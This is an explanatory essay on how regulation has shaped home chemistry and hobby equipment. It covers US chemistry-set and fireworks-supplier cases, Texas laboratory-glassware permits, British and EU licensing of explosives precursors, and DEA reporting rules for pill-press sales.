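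Makers of classroom science kits objected to the testing and in 2010 asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) for an exemption. Their kits often contain ordinary objects, such as a paper clip for a lesson on magnets, which nobody has to test when a teacher buys them at an office supply shop. That September the commission voted 3–2 for a definition of "children's product" that did not give the kits a blanket exemption. The testing rules mostly did not apply to high school kits, because their users are over 12, so the cost fell on materials for younger pupils. In 2012 the CPSC invited small-batch manufacturers, on its website, to register for relief from some of the tests. This helped makers with low sales, but not a large supplier whose kits contained many different parts.

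### United Nuclear

The CPSC's best-known case involving amateur chemistry was about fireworks. United Nuclear, a New Mexico company founded by Robert Lazar, sold chemicals and scientific supplies by mail. Reason's *Underground Chemistry* describes a raid on the business by two dozen officers with M-16 rifles. According to *Don't Try This at Home*, the 2006 *Wired* article that made the case famous, the company got its computers back within days and then heard nothing from the authorities for three years.

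United Nuclear pleaded guilty to three criminal counts of selling banned hazardous substances across state lines. A federal magistrate judge fined it $7,500 and put it on probation for three years. Good Jobs First's *Violation Tracker Individual Record* dates the sentence to July 20, 2007. The company, Lazar and an accountant named Joy White also accepted a consent decree, a court order agreed between the parties. According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *New Mexico Company Fined Ordered To Stop Selling Illegal Fireworks Components*, the decree permanently limits how much of certain fireworks-related chemicals they may sell and bans them from selling fuses and firework casings. It also required the company to destroy its remaining stock. United Nuclear could still sell other things.

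The Consumer Product Safety Commission had recently won a similar case against the supplier Firefox Enterprises, decided by a federal judge in Idaho in December 2006. The commission's *CPSC Wins Major Court Victory Upholding Authority to Protect Consumers* (2007) presents the ruling as confirmation that the agency can stop sales of chemicals as well as finished fireworks.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had reason to worry about these suppliers. Its *Pennsylvania Man Sentenced to Federal Prison for Repeatedly Selling Illegal Fireworks Components* reports that in 2004 a customer of another company, Pyrotek, died after an explosion blew off his hands while he was making illegal fireworks at home. The same release says that the ban covers components "designed to build" illegal fireworks, which defines them by purpose. A fuse or a cardboard casing easily fits that definition. The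 chemicals are harder to classify because they have other uses, and a quantity limit affects all of the company's customers, whatever their plans.

*Wired* described the CPSC's campaign as one of several forces "producing a chilling effect on amateur research in chemistry", along with laws against methamphetamine production, national security concerns and, in schools, fear of liability. The United Nuclear case restricted one supplier. The article's broader claim is plausible, since home chemists depend on the few companies willing to sell small quantities to private addresses, but a single prosecution doesn't show how many chemists gave up the hobby.

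### A permit to buy a flask in Texas

In 1989, Texas began controlling sales of laboratory equipment, including glassware, because methamphetamine makers need it. Buyers had to hold a permit from the Department of Public Safety unless they were exempt.

The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Laws and Regulations* defines chemical laboratory apparatus as equipment "designed, made or adapted to manufacture a controlled substance". It lists condensers, funnels and the Erlenmeyer flask, a cone-shaped flask found in most school laboratories, among the items included. Because it names ordinary glassware, this purpose definition works in practice as a capability definition.

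Educational and research programmes could avoid the permit requirement, because *Tex. Health and Safety Code Section 481.0621* exempts people who sell to them and instead requires state education authorities to agree on reporting arrangements with the police department. A student could therefore use a flask at school without any paperwork of their own, but needed a permit to buy the same flask for a home laboratory.

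Industry complained about the rules too. *Texas Senate Bill SB1666 House Committee Report / Analysis* (2015) notes that sellers had to keep detailed records of items such as beakers, and that chemical manufacturers had many of these items. The legislature amended the record-keeping section in May 2015.

In September 2019 Texas repealed the permit, along with the offence of not having one. According to the Texas Department of Public Safety's *86th Texas Legislature Repeals Requirement for a Permit* (2020), anyone who uses the equipment must still report losses and thefts, keep records and inventories, and let officers inspect those records. Sellers must keep a record of each transaction for two years, according to the department's *Precursor Chemical and Laboratory Apparatus* (2020). Under *Health & Safety Code Section 481.080*, a private buyer must sign for the glassware and fully describe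 how they will use it. Knowingly breaking the record-keeping rules is still a felony under *Tex. Health & Safety Code Section 481.138* (1997).

Texas moved from a licence to transaction reporting. This is a real improvement for hobbyists, who no longer have to wait for permission, but they still have to explain themselves to a shop in writing. Official guidance can also lag behind a repeal. Training slides that the Texas A&M University System (2024) revised more than four years after the repeal still covered transfers of glassware to people without a state permit. These statutes and guidance documents show what Texas required of hobbyists, but not whether the state ever prosecuted one over a flask.

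### Victor Deeb's basement

The most widely repeated story about a home laboratory is that of Victor Deeb, a retired chemist with several patents. In August 2008 an air conditioner caught fire in his home in Marlborough, Massachusetts. He called the fire department, and the authorities found hundreds of chemicals in his basement. They kept him out of the house for three days while they dismantled his laboratory, although officials could not name a rule he had broken.

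Reason's *Perfectly Sane Scientist Apprehended* quotes the local newspaper, the *Worcester Telegram & Gazette*, on what officials found. The state's environmental agency reported no radiological or biological risk, and no mercury or poison. Some compounds were potentially explosive, but no more dangerous than typical household cleaning products. The city's code enforcement officer, Pamela Wilderman, said, "I think Mr. Deeb has crossed a line somewhere," but she was not citing him for anything at that point.

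Wilderman also said that the laboratory was not "a customary home occupation", a phrase used in rules on running a business from home. This suggests that the line she had in mind was the one drawn by those rules. Thompson (2008), in *Home science under attack*, quotes the remark and calls the episode tyranny. He had just written a guide to home chemistry, so he was hardly neutral, and he says only that officials "apparently" had no warrant. He is right, though, that they took the chemicals first and looked for a violation afterwards.

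Fire departments have good reason to be careful, because some home chemical collections are dangerous and firefighters can't tell at a glance which ones. That same year, the US Environmental Protection Agency removed more than 2,500 containers from the home of a retired person in North Brunswick, New Jersey, who had once made perfumes and pesticides there. The agency's *North Brunswick, N.J., Home Required Emergency Cleanup* (2008) reports that a bomb squad took away several pounds of picric acid, which can explode. In July 2026, crews spent a day clearing explosive and radioactive materials from an unoccupied house in Lexington, Massachusetts, according to the Massachusetts Department of Fire Services' *Lexington Fire, DFS Hazmat, and State Police Bomb Squad Resolve Hazardous Materials* (2026).

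A radio amateur can produce a call sign and a set of technical limits that their station meets. Deeb and other home chemists had nothing comparable to show, though some wanted something similar. Bobe (2008), in *Underground Science & Home Chemistry Labs*, relays a comment that a hobbyist named Ernst made to *Chemical & Engineering News*. Ernst said that hobbyists wanted to be left alone to experiment, provided they had "a reasonable way" to find out what the rules were. Jepson, in *Chemical & Engineering News on home science labs*, quotes the magazine's article as mentioning that Osamu Shimomura, who had just shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, ran a small laboratory in his basement 90 miles from Deeb's house.

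### Did regulation kill the chemistry set?

Rosie Cook, a curator at the Chemical Heritage Foundation, told Smithsonian magazine that the death of the chemistry set was "almost an unintended consequence of the rise in consumer protection laws". The chemist Roald Hoffmann, another Nobel laureate, put it more strongly in the *Wired* article: "Now the potential for stinks and bangs has been legislated out."

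The dates only partly support this view. The Gilbert company went out of business in 1967, before the toy safety law of 1969 and five years before Congress created the CPSC. Only the 1960 law, which required labels, and the 1966 law, which had the exception, came early enough to hurt Gilbert. Porter lasted until 1984, about twelve years after the CPSC's creation.

Distillations says that acids and alcohol lamps disappeared after the 1960 law. Smithsonian magazine is more exact, saying that the law required labels and the manufacturers removed the items. They may have had little choice commercially, because few parents want to give a child a present marked "DANGER". The law probably did change the sets, partly through customers' reactions and companies' guesses about those reactions. Instruction booklets shrank from more than 100 pages to 25 or 30 pages of safe, routine experiments, which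 the law did not require. Distillations also says the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 restricted some chemicals, though by then the sets had been in decline for years.

Parents were becoming more nervous anyway. *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, and the birth defects caused by the drug thalidomide had damaged chemistry's reputation. By the mid-1960s both big manufacturers assured buyers on the box that the contents were nontoxic and would not explode. Newspapers that had once announced new sets now advised parents to lock the sets away from younger children.

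The companies' founders had also died, Gilbert in 1961 and Harold Porter in 1963. John Tyler, a collector who wrote a history of Chemcraft, told Chemistry World that neither business had any real direction afterwards. He also points to a series of high-profile lawsuits in the 1970s. The federal exception keeps a set from being banned, but an injured child's parents can still sue, so a manufacturer could comply with every regulation and still decide that glassware and heat weren't worth the risk. Insurance may have pushed companies the same way, but the evidence for that is thinner, mostly a remark by the neurologist Oliver Sacks about American "hysteria about risks and insurance".

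Competition from other toys is the weakest of the explanations. Distillations mentions children's enthusiasm for computer games, but these came too late to have hurt Gilbert in 1967. They could have delayed a recovery.

Chemistry sets made a partial return in the late 1980s, even though the hazardous substances law and its exception were still in force. Thames & Kosmos later sold its large sets under the same statute, and a toy retailer reported strong Christmas sales of them. In 2013 John Farrell Kuhns, who ran a science club with more than 1,000 student members, raised money online for an "heirloom" chemistry set. When safety specialists asked about benzene, which causes cancer, he replied that he sold it, but never to children or in the sets (Westervelt, 2013, *Heirloom Chemistry Set Kickstarter Project*).

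These later sets show that ambitious chemistry sets were legal to sell, but they were expensive or made in small numbers, while the Porter range had started at a dollar. Regulation seems to have made the sets duller and helped to end the cheap, mass-market ones, alongside lawsuits, worried parents and two badly led companies. The histories don't give yearly sales, so they can't establish how much each factor mattered.

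### Injuries and lost scientists

Neither side of this argument uses good numbers. The histories mention accidents and lawsuits but give no injury rate for chemistry sets, so we can't tell from them how many children the safety rules protected. The 2004 death involved an adult customer's illegal fireworks, so it is weak evidence about the risk of toys. Michelle Francl, a chemist at Bryn Mawr College, also gave no figures when she told Smithsonian magazine that football and cycling are riskier than most of what a child could do with a set, and that fatal chemical accidents at home tend to come from adults mixing bleach with other products.

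The evidence that the decline of chemistry sets harmed science education comes mainly from the memories of successful chemists. Chemistry World collected childhood memories from eleven Nobel laureates, and eight of them mention a chemistry set. Robert Curl, who got one when he was nine, decided within a week to become a chemist. Such stories show that a set can matter a great deal to one child, but not how many chemists the country lost when the sets declined, because nobody collected the memories of children who owned a set and took up something else. One Gilbert set in the Smithsonian's collection came from a man who had played with it with his brother and later became a librarian.

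Some of the laureates also got supplies elsewhere. William Lipscomb bought extra chemicals through his father's account at the drugstore, and Kary Mullis found that the local shop stocked whatever his set lacked. For children like them, a shop's willingness to sell to them may have mattered as much as what was in the set. *Wired* reported only that some educators "speculate" that a lack of laboratory experience puts young people off scientific careers. To test that, researchers would need to compare children who had access to a set with similar children who didn't, since parents who bought one were probably already keener on science.

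## Licences for home chemists in Britain and the European Union

In Great Britain, a private person can get a licence for certain poisons and explosives precursors and show it to a shop or a police officer. Explosives precursors are ordinary chemicals that people can also use to make explosives. Victor Deeb and other American home chemists had no equivalent licence. The European Union has similar rules but leaves each member state to decide whether to issue licences at all. Whether a British home chemist gets a licence depends on who they are and what they want the chemical for, not on passing a test as a radio amateur must.

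### The British licence

Britain began licensing private buyers of explosives precursors in September 2014, and in 2015 it brought poisons into the same scheme under an amended Poisons Act 1972. A member of the public needs an explosives precursors and poisons licence to import, acquire, possess or use any substance the Act lists as regulated. Anyone can buy a substance listed as reportable without a licence, but the seller must tell the authorities if the purchase looks suspicious.

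Home chemists need a licence for most regulated precursors only above a set concentration. The Home Office's *Licensing for home users of poisons and explosive precursors* lists limits of 12% by weight for hydrogen peroxide and 15% for sulphuric acid, for example. Such limits spare most households, because disinfectants, shampoos and carpet cleaners can contain low concentrations of precursors, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2018). The limits are also easy to apply, because a shop can check a percentage against a list, whereas a definition based on purpose would require someone to judge the customer's intentions.

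A concentration limit works only if the weaker product is still useful but much harder to misuse. Britain has no such limit for hexamine or for most of the listed poisons, so private users need a licence for them at any strength.

Sulphuric acid became a regulated precursor in 2018, and hexamine, hydrochloric acid and phosphoric acid followed in October 2023. Because the law covers possession as well as purchase, each addition affects people who already own the chemical. Keeping sulphuric acid without a licence became an offence four months after the sales restriction began.

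An application costs £39.50, the amount set in *The Control of Poisons and Explosives Precursors Regulations 2015* (2015). The Home Office's *Explosives precursors and poisons licences* (2014), a page last updated in April 2026, lists many changes to the guidance but no new fee. Applicants specify which chemicals they want, in what concentrations and volumes, and what they will use them for. The licence is tied to the address where they store and use the chemicals. The Home Office then checks their criminal record and health. An older official guide, *Frequently asked questions*, required applicants to be registered with a doctor and to let officials contact that doctor. Applicants who are not UK citizens also need a certificate of good conduct from the police in their own country.

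The Home Office automatically refuses a licence to anyone who could use a safer alternative, which rules out applications for unblocking pipes and most other cleaning. It keeps the fee, but a refused applicant can ask it to reconsider.

A licence lasts at most three years, or less if the holder's identity document expires sooner. An American radio licence lasts ten. While licensed, holders must tell the Home Office about any criminal conviction, including most motoring offences, and about changes in their mental health that might affect their ability to handle the chemicals safely.

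The Home Office won't process applications from under-18s for corrosive substances covered by the Offensive Weapons Act 2019, so a 15-year-old who could qualify for an American radio licence can't obtain those chemicals for a home laboratory in Britain, however good they are at chemistry. Northern Ireland has its own licence for explosives precursors and doesn't recognise the British one. The Northern Ireland Office's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors in Northern Ireland* lists two tiers, with fees of £100 and £35.

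### Buying a bottle

The licence holder still has to find a seller and pass the seller's checks. The Home Office's *Supplying explosives precursors and poisons* tells shops to compare the customer's face with their photo identification, check that the licence covers the substance, concentration and volume, and record the sale on the back of the licence. Only a pharmacist, or someone working under one, may sell regulated poisons to the public.

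Sellers must report a suspicious sale or attempted sale within 24 hours, even if the chemical is only reportable. Officials suggest looking out for customers who appear nervous, insist on paying cash, buy a strange combination of products or don't know how to handle the products they are buying. This is sensible advice, but a beginner could easily fit several of those descriptions. When the Home Office consulted on the scheme in 2013, major retailers worried that some of the signs might lead staff to discriminate unlawfully.

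Possessing a regulated substance without a licence carries up to two years in prison, a fine or both. The same maximum applies to a shop that sells one to an unlicensed member of the public. In England and Wales, failing to report a suspicious transaction can bring three months in prison.

### Schools and professional users

People who buy regulated chemicals for their trade, business or profession don't need a licence. For precursors, the Home Office requires the seller to record the buyer's name and address, check photo identification, ask what the business or public body does, and judge whether the purchase fits that work. The seller must keep the record for 18 months. Neither the Home Office guidance nor the EU regulation mentions schools by name, but a school buying chemicals for lessons would normally count as a professional user. Its pupils can then use the chemicals in class without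 a licence, but a pupil who wants to repeat the experiment at home counts as a member of the public.

The exemption has also been a weakness. The EU's first regulation, passed in 2013, didn't count companies and other legal entities as members of the general public, so they could obtain restricted chemicals even if their work didn't require them. The European Commission found that attackers had bought precursors by falsely claiming professional use. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) therefore requires a professional user to have a "demonstrable need" connected with their work. It also counts an organisation as a member of the general public when it acts outside any trade, business or profession, so a club of home chemists can't escape the rules by incorporating.

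### The European choice between a ban and a licence

The 2013 regulation, which applied from September 2014, restricted private access to seven chemicals above set concentrations. Member states could ban private use, license it, or have sellers register each purchase. By 2018, according to the European Commission, twelve states banned all the restricted substances and eight licensed them all. The other eight mixed these approaches, mostly by banning some substances and requiring registration for others.

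Registration proved the weakest of these. Hobbyists could register easily, but so could terrorists, especially those who expected to die and had little reason to hide their names. The Commission reported that investigators often found after an attack that the perpetrators had bought precursors under their real names. Britain, then a member state, had already rejected registration because it gave officials no chance to assess buyers before the sale.

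The 2019 regulation, which has applied since February 2021, abolished registration. Restricted precursors are now off limits to the public unless a member state chooses to issue licences, and no state can license concentrations above an upper limit. The licensing authority must consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker product or a substitute would do, the applicant's background, and how they plan to store it. The fee can't exceed the cost of processing the application, and applicants can appeal.

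The table compares the EU limits, as adopted in 2019, with the British ones. Percentages are by weight.

| Substance | Britain: licence needed above | EU: restricted above | EU: no licence possible above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen peroxide | 12% | 12% | 35% |
| Nitric acid | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| Sulphuric acid | 15% | 15% | 40% |
| Nitromethane | 30% | 16% | No upper limit in practice (100%) |
| Ammonium nitrate | 16% nitrogen | 16% nitrogen | 16% nitrogen |
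| Potassium chlorate and perchlorate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Hydrochloric acid | 10% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Hexamine | Any strength | Reporting only | Reporting only |

Britain requires licences for more substances than the EU does, but sets no maximum strength that a licence can cover. Small differences in the limits can greatly affect a particular hobby. A model-engine fuel containing 20% nitromethane needs no licence in Britain. The same fuel requires one in EU states that license nitromethane, and private customers can't have it in states with a ban.

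Before it left the EU, Britain was one of the states that issued licences. A home chemist there who wanted 20% hydrogen peroxide could pay the fee, explain the purpose and, if approved, buy it. In the twelve states with a complete ban, the shop had to refuse, however good the customer's reason or clean their record. The customer could use a solution of 12% or less, find another chemical or give up the experiment. The two systems had the same effect on people whose experiments worked with the weaker solution.

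The European Commission found that some states granted licences by default, while others refused them unless there was a specific reason to grant one. A hobbyist in one of the stricter states might be little better off than under a ban.

### What hobbyists told the government

Before choosing its system, the Home Office asked the public about a ban, registration and licensing. It received 45 responses between November 2013 and January 2014, 42% of them from home users. The Home Office reported very little support for a ban. Some respondents said a ban would be disastrous for their hobbies, and none of the home users knew of alternatives to the chemicals they used. The government said it rejected a ban because of the effect on home users and businesses.

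Of the nineteen people who said which restricted chemicals they used, twelve used potassium perchlorate, eleven potassium chlorate, five nitromethane, five nitric acid and four hydrogen peroxide. The EU's 2019 regulation later ended licensing for chlorates and perchlorates on the ground that, above the limit, "there exists no legitimate use by members of the general public". The nineteen were not a representative sample, but their answers suggest that private demand existed, and that EU lawmakers either hadn't noticed it or didn't consider it a good enough reason to keep licensing.

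Home users' main worry about licensing was the price, especially for people who needed only a little of a chemical. Of the 17 who named the most they would pay, nine chose £20 or less, and only four chose a range entirely above the eventual £39.50 fee. But seven of the nine who answered a separate question said they would keep buying the chemicals if they needed a licence. People often object to a fee in a consultation and then pay it, and £39.50 over three years is about £13 a year.

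Licensed hobbyists had more influence later. In a consultation from December 2021 to March 2022, the Home Office proposed upper concentration limits like the EU's. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Control of Explosives Precursors and Poisons Regulations 2023* (2023) reports that the vast majority of negative responses came from members of the public who objected to this. They argued that the limits would hurt licence holders disproportionately without making anyone safer, and the Home Office dropped the proposal.

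There is little evidence that schools responded to these consultations. The Home Office's 2014 breakdown of respondents has no category for them, and only one of the 83 respondents to the Commission's public consultation was an academic or research institution. Schools may have had little to say because the professional exemption covered them. Pupils who did chemistry at home had no organisation like the American Radio Relay League to represent them.

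### What a low number of licences would mean

Some respondents in 2013 expected few people to apply, and feared that this would push up the fee. Figures on licences for British home chemists are much harder to find than the number of Americans who hold a radio licence. When the Home Office told Parliament about the 2023 changes, it did not give the number of applications, grants, refusals or licences in force. Since 2022, EU states that issue licences have had to send the Commission yearly figures on applications and licences issued, along with the most common reasons for refusal.

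Even a complete count would be hard to interpret without knowing how many people used the chemicals before the scheme began. A low count could mean that few people had ever wanted strong chemicals at home.

It could also mean that people had switched to something else. Some respondents to the Commission's consultation said people had to look for other substances to continue their hobbies, at some extra cost. Depending on the chemical, between 18% and 45% of respondents thought no unrestricted substance or concentration could effectively replace it. Most respondents were businesses or organisations, and only 11% used restricted precursors outside work, so these figures are a poor guide to what a home chemist can manage without. The British home users who knew of no alternatives knew their own hobbies better, but they also had a reason to say they knew of none.

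The third possibility is that licensing deterred people, and the answers about fees give this some support. But those answers leave out people put off by a medical check or by having to tell the Home Office that they keep dangerous chemicals at home, as well as people who would have taken up the hobby later.

Hobbyists also depend on shops being willing to sell to them. Most businesses in the British consultation said that checking licences would not stop them selling to the public. Elsewhere in Europe, some companies withdrew products containing restricted substances, and the European Commission reported that consumers in some licensing states had significant difficulty finding them. A licence is of little use if nobody will sell to its holder, and someone who knows that may not apply. The reports of these supply problems are the most convincing evidence of lost hobby activity, because they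 come from national authorities describing what happened rather than from hobbyists predicting it, but they don't include the number of people affected.

Renewal figures would help to separate these explanations. People who paid for a licence evidently wanted the chemicals, so if many did not renew the first time, that would suggest the rules or the lack of sellers had discouraged them, although some would have lost interest anyway.

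### Did the rules prevent attacks?

Homemade explosives were used in most recent terrorist attacks in the EU, so governments had a strong reason to act. In the clearest success, a German shop reported a suspicious purchase of precursors in 2015, and the report helped police stop a planned attack on a cycle race in Frankfurt. One member state also told the Commission of at least six cases in which people had come from countries with stricter rules to buy precursors. Sellers or officials identified the purchases as suspicious, which led to investigations and arrests.

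These cases are better evidence for suspicious-transaction reporting than for licences. A shop can report a worrying customer whether or not the law requires the customer to have a licence. The evidence for access restrictions is less direct. Some member states saw a significant drop in police cases involving precursors after 2014, and authorities in some licensing states said that scarcity in shops had reduced illegal use. The European Commission didn't compare licensing states with those that had bans in a way that could show which system worked better.

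Attackers used homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, and Manchester and Parsons Green in 2017, all after the first regulation took effect. The Commission found that in a number of cases terrorists had acquired precursors covered by the rules legally, or at least without stealing them, and concluded that the restrictions needed to be tighter. That may be right, but the same facts could support better enforcement of the existing rules, since many retailers didn't know about them and some states rarely inspected shops. The Commission withheld details of individual attacks for security reasons, so outsiders can't check which rule would have stopped which purchase.

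The Home Office's *EU Regulation on the Marketing and Use of Explosives Precursors* (2014) estimated the net cost of the British scheme at £20.7 million, nearly all of it to business. The Home Office estimated that the 2023 changes would cost about £0.6 million over ten years and gave no monetary value for their benefits. Preventing one bombing would easily justify that cost, but nobody has shown that the changes have prevented one. The government must publish its first review of the changes by October 2028.

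## Reporting the sale of pill presses in the United States

In the United States, anyone who sells a machine for making tablets or filling capsules must check the buyer's identity and report the sale to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency that enforces drug laws. The buyer does not need permission, unlike a British home chemist buying a strong acid. The seller does most of the paperwork, unless a hobbyist orders from another country and becomes the importer.

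### Counterfeit pills and ordinary ones

Drug traffickers use pill presses to turn powdered fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, into copies of prescription medicines such as oxycodone and Xanax. Many people who take these pills don't know what is in them. DEA (2024) estimated that 110,757 Americans died from drug poisoning in 2022, and that fentanyl was involved in roughly 70% of those deaths.

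The DEA seized more than 79 million fake fentanyl pills in 2023 and, according to its *Pill Press Resources*, more than 47 million in 2025. Presses remain important despite that fall. *Crapo, Moody Target Fentanyl Pill Presses in New Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office, cites DEA intelligence that cartels are shipping more fentanyl as powder and pressing it inside the United States. A tabletop press can make up to 5,000 pills an hour, so one machine in a garage can supply many customers.

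Most other users of the machines have ordinary reasons for using them. When the DEA rewrote its reporting rules in 2016, it acknowledged that legitimate companies commonly use the machines to make medicines and nutritional supplements. Compounding pharmacies, which prepare medicines for individual patients, fill capsules by the tray. University laboratories press powders into tablets to study how the tablets dissolve, and pharmacy students learn both to fill capsules and to press tablets. Some people fill capsules at home with herbs or supplements, to save money or avoid the taste. There is no good count of these home users.

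### When a plastic tray is a machine

DEA's *Regulated Machines (Tableting and Encapsulating)* quotes the definitions in a federal regulation, 21 CFR 1300.02. A tableting machine includes "any manual, semi-automatic, or fully automatic equipment which may be used" to compact or mould powder, granules or semi-solid material into solid tablets. An encapsulating machine includes any such equipment that may be used to fill shells or capsules with almost any material.

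These are very broad capability definitions. On a plain reading, even a cheap capsule filler is an encapsulating machine, because it is manual equipment that people use to fill capsules. It is typically a plastic plate with rows of holes that hold the empty capsules while the user spreads powder over them. It has no motor, and nobody could run a drug business of any size with one. The definitions have no minimum speed, size or price. They also don't mention drugs, so a hand press for mints or bath tablets seems to count as a tableting machine.

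A hobbyist could argue that Congress regulated "machines" and that a plastic plate isn't one. A court might agree, since the DEA's wording, taken literally, would also cover a small funnel. But the agency evidently had hand-operated equipment in mind, because its 2016 rule, *Revision of Import and Export Requirements for Controlled Substances*, requires sellers and importers to state whether each machine is manual or electric. Officials could use that detail to ignore the hand-operated ones, but the seller still has to file the report.

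### Buying from an American seller

If a student in Ohio orders a small hand press from an American dealer, the dealer must report the order orally to its local DEA office as soon as it is placed. The DEA used to ask for this report at the "earliest practicable opportunity". The 2016 rule required it when the order is placed, so that agents would have time to act before the machine left the dealer.

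The student then has to prove their identity, which for an individual buyer means giving the dealer at least a signature, a driver's licence and one other form of identification, according to the DEA's *Notification of Reports for Regulated Machine Import/Export/Domestic Transfer*, a notice from March 2026. After shipping the press, the dealer has 15 calendar days to file DEA Form 452 through the agency's website. The report doesn't count as filed until the DEA reviews the form and assigns it a transaction identification number.

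The dealer must also keep a record for two years. The record must include the date, each party's identity, a description of the machine and how the dealer transferred it. DEA staff may inspect and copy the record.

The student doesn't have to fill in a federal form, pay a federal fee or wait for approval. They also don't have to register the press afterwards, because the Controlled Substances Act, the main federal drug law, doesn't require people who own or trade these machines to register. This is a much lighter burden than the British chemicals licence, and the main drawback for the buyer is that a drug enforcement agency now has their name.

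The identification rule is harder for young people to meet, because in most of the country a 15-year-old can't hold a driver's licence. The DEA's notice lists no alternative for people who don't drive, so a cautious dealer might turn them away.

The paperwork gives dealers their own reason to avoid small customers. DEA's *Regulated Transactions in Tableting/Encapsulating Machine* (2023) estimates that 274 filers submit about 25,208 forms a year and spend 8,367 hours on them, or 20 minutes a form, not counting the telephone call. That time hardly matters on the sale of a factory press, but it could wipe out the profit on a plastic capsule tray.

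Hobbyists who pass on a machine take on the seller's duties. The law's definition of a "regulated person" includes any individual who distributes a machine, and it exempts domestic transfers only within a single business or other regulated person. Read literally, the law requires someone who sells a used capsule filler to a neighbour to telephone the DEA, check two forms of identification and file Form 452, though probably few people do.

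Some buyers also face state rules. In Texas, the rules on laboratory glassware cover tableting and encapsulating machines, so a private buyer must sign for a press and describe how they will use it.

### Ordering from abroad

A hobbyist who buys a cheaper pill press from a foreign website is an importer under American law, and therefore the regulated person, though they may expect only to pay the seller and wait for a parcel.

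They first need an account on the DEA's system. The instructions for opening one are for "a company or person", but the DEA calls it a company user account and requires a "DEA Corporate Administrator" to enrol. An individual buying a single machine for home use would presumably have to enrol as their own administrator.

An importer must file Form 452 at least 15 calendar days before the press is due to reach the port, with a separate form for each shipment, and can't go ahead until the DEA issues a transaction number. A domestic buyer, by contrast, can be using the press before the written report is due. The import rule comes close to a licence, although it permits a broad range of uses. It allows imports for "medical, commercial, scientific, or other legitimate uses", which should include filling capsules with turmeric.

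The importer must file the details of the completed transaction within 30 days of the machine's arrival or 10 days of a written request from the DEA, whichever comes first. If customs refuses to release the shipment, the importer must report the refusal within five business days and submit an amended form before trying again.

Until recently a small importer could easily have missed the requirement, but in 2026 the government began building it into its electronic customs system. According to a notice from US Customs and Border Protection (CBP, 2026), from 21 March the system issued a warning when a flagged entry lacked the DEA's data, and from 4 May it would reject the entry.

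Customs brokers have responded with their own forms. Deringer's *Regulated Machines Disclaim Declaration* (2026) asks importers of other goods to certify that their shipment contains no tableting or encapsulating machines. It reprints the federal definitions and warns that the authorities may seize a machine if the importer breaks the rules. Many people importing a box of plastic capsule trays would sign it in good faith, even though the definitions, as worded, probably cover the trays.

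### Online marketplaces

The DEA has aimed most of its public pressure at the websites where people buy presses. In 2019 it began contacting more than two dozen online retailers, other websites and domain registrars about the sales and the reporting rules. DEA (2020) announced that Amazon had become the first to ban all sales of tableting machines, encapsulating machines and pill punches. Etsy, which specialises in handmade and craft goods, later banned presses and stamps too.

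These bans go much further than the law, which lets anyone with the right identification buy a press. They also make sense for a marketplace, which earns a modest profit on a small press but would have to verify every buyer, report every sale, and risk large penalties for mistakes. In its 2020 announcement, the DEA described its outreach as encouraging both compliance and "restriction of the sale of these products", so it plainly didn't mind companies going beyond the rules.

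On 31 January 2024, eBay agreed to pay $59 million. In *eBay to Pay $59 Million to Settle Controlled Substances Act Allegations*, the Department of Justice alleged that eBay had failed to follow the identification, record-keeping and reporting rules for thousands of presses and capsule machines sold through its site. Some of the presses could make thousands of pills an hour. eBay also agreed to maintain and strengthen its controls on sales of presses, capsule machines and counterfeit moulds, stamps and dies, the tools that shape and mark tablets.

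The settlement resolved allegations, and no court found eBay liable. The Partnership for Safe Medicines' *eBay and the Department of Justice settle over pill press sales* (2024) quotes a statement in which the company "expressly denies" the allegations. The partnership, which had monitored online press sales for years, credited eBay with successful efforts to suppress those sales.

The government's evidence is a good argument for reporting. Investigators found that hundreds of people who bought presses on eBay had also bought counterfeit moulds, stamps or dies, and that prosecutors had since convicted many press buyers of trafficking counterfeit pills. Someone who buys a press and a die that copies a brand-name medicine is very unlikely to be making a legal product such as vitamins. An agency with complete records could look for that combination and leave other buyers alone.

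Other marketplaces probably learned most from the size of the payment. Gilbert (2024), in *Stop the Presses!*, found it ironic that the fourth-largest civil settlement under the Controlled Substances Act involved no sale of a controlled substance. Even if eBay's users had sold 10,000 machines, eBay would have paid $5,900 per machine. No marketplace earns close to that from a capsule filler, so a complete ban is the safer business decision.

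The DEA followed the settlement with its letter to online companies on 26 February 2024. The agency reminded them that platforms selling presses are generally regulated persons, and must collect information on the buyer and seller and notify the DEA of each sale. Anne Milgram, who then ran the DEA, promised to hold companies accountable if they turned "a blind eye".

### Missing hobbyists

No documented case has surfaced of the DEA prosecuting or fining a lawful hobbyist, student or home capsule-maker under these rules, or depriving one of a machine. Published enforcement cases involve fentanyl, counterfeit dies and large companies. This may reflect good judgement by agents, who have little reason to pursue people filling capsules with plastic trays when traffickers' pills are killing people.

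But such cases would be hard to find even if they were common. A person who loses a $30 parcel at customs is unlikely to hire a lawyer, and newspapers are unlikely to report it. When a marketplace removes a listing, would-be buyers may never know that a federal rule was involved. Home capsule-makers have no national association to collect complaints.

Official figures don't show how many hobbyists import pill presses. The DEA's paperwork estimate lists businesses, non-profit institutions and governments as affected, but not private individuals. Its 274 filers average 92 forms a year each, so they must be mostly dealers and commercial importers. If many hobbyists were importing presses and reporting them, there should be far more filers. Either few hobbyists import presses or few of those who do file the form.

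The second possibility would be a problem even if no one were prosecuted. When many people unknowingly break a rule, officials have wide discretion over whom to pursue. Careful hobbyists are also at a disadvantage, because those who read the regulation face a 15-day filing period and a "corporate administrator", while those who have never heard of it place the order right away. The DEA could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many forms it receives from individuals and how many small machines customs turns away.

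### Serial numbers, registries and new crimes

Three main proposals in Congress would tighten the rules. One, the U.S. Senate's *Fight Illicit Pill Presses Act* (2025), which Senator John Cornyn introduced with five colleagues from both parties, would require permanent serial numbers on machines, dies and punches, the rods that compress the powder inside the dies. Another, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop the Opioid Pill Presser and Fentanyl Act* (2025), or STOPP Act, would add a national registry and make manufacturers, importers and dealers register every year.

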